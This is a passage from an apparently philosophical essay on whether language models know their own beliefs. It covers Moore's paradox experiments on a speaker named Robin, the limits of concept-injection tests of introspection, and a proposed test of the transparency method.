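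The models' judgements of absurdity therefore seem to depend on what the speaker is doing. To test whether these judgements come from reasoning about the speaker's state of mind, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that Robin might be in and asked each model how likely she was to say various things in each one. Separately, they asked which of these situations she was probably in if she had uttered the Moorean sentence. If a model interprets Robin by predicting what she would say, it should pick only situations in which it predicts she would say that sentence.

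Most of the models did not do this. In one situation, Robin has checked and has good evidence that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe that it is false. She is like someone who knows that engineers have tested a glass walkway but still can't believe it is safe. Most models predicted that she would say only that the walkway was not safe. But when told that she had uttered the Moorean sentence, many of them inferred that she was in this situation. Having the models write out their reasoning made such mismatches more common.

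The models interpreted Robin sensibly despite the mismatch, and their mistake seems to be in predicting what she would say. Zheng and colleagues themselves think that a Moorean sentence makes sense in this situation, and Silins said much the same about his nervous airline passenger. Since the models interpret Robin sensibly despite these predictions, they are probably not relying on them to interpret her.

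The models' written reasoning suggests that they often rely on a rule instead. When Robin's situation was unspecified, the model applied a rule to reach the answer "no" in 70 per cent of the samples that Zheng and colleagues analysed. It either named Moore's paradox or stated that people who assert something imply that they believe it. No sample contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but models trained on so much text about Moore's paradox would plausibly recall what philosophers have said about it.

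These experiments are about Robin's beliefs, not the models' own. They matter for self-knowledge because Shoemaker's George was supposed to avoid Moorean sentences because he is rational and understands what belief is. A model could instead avoid them just because it has learned that they sound absurd. So if a model never says "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", that is weak evidence that it knows what it believes, or even that it fully grasps the concept of belief.

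### Testing transparency

Concept injection tests inner monitoring, because a model passes by detecting a change in its own state, as Armstrong's self-scanner would. Singh and colleagues say their criticism applies only to this kind of introspection, and that accounts like Byrne's are easier to satisfy. If Byrne is right, a model could fail every injection test and still know what it believes. Detecting an injected thought about dust also does not show that a model knows any of its beliefs, because having the concept of dust active is not the same as believing something about dust.

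A test of transparency would compare a model's answers to "Is it the case that p?" and "Do you believe that p?" Agreement about well-known facts would show little, because a model could answer the second question by reporting what most people believe. A more informative test would use claims that the model gets wrong, or that it accepts only because of something it has just read, such as the false statement that Rome is the capital of France. If the model uses the transparency method, its answers about its own beliefs should follow its mistakes, but its answers about what other people believe should not. Researchers could also ask the model to suppose that Rome is the capital. If it then said that it believed this, it would make the same mistake as Valaris's Fred, who applied the doxastic schema to a supposition.

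A model that answered yes to the first question and no to the second would in effect have asserted a Moorean sentence. If researchers asked both questions in the same conversation, a model that had learned about Moore's paradox could match its second answer to its first just to avoid the absurdity. Researchers would therefore have to ask the questions in separate conversations and find a way to discount answers that state only that, as an AI, the model has no beliefs.
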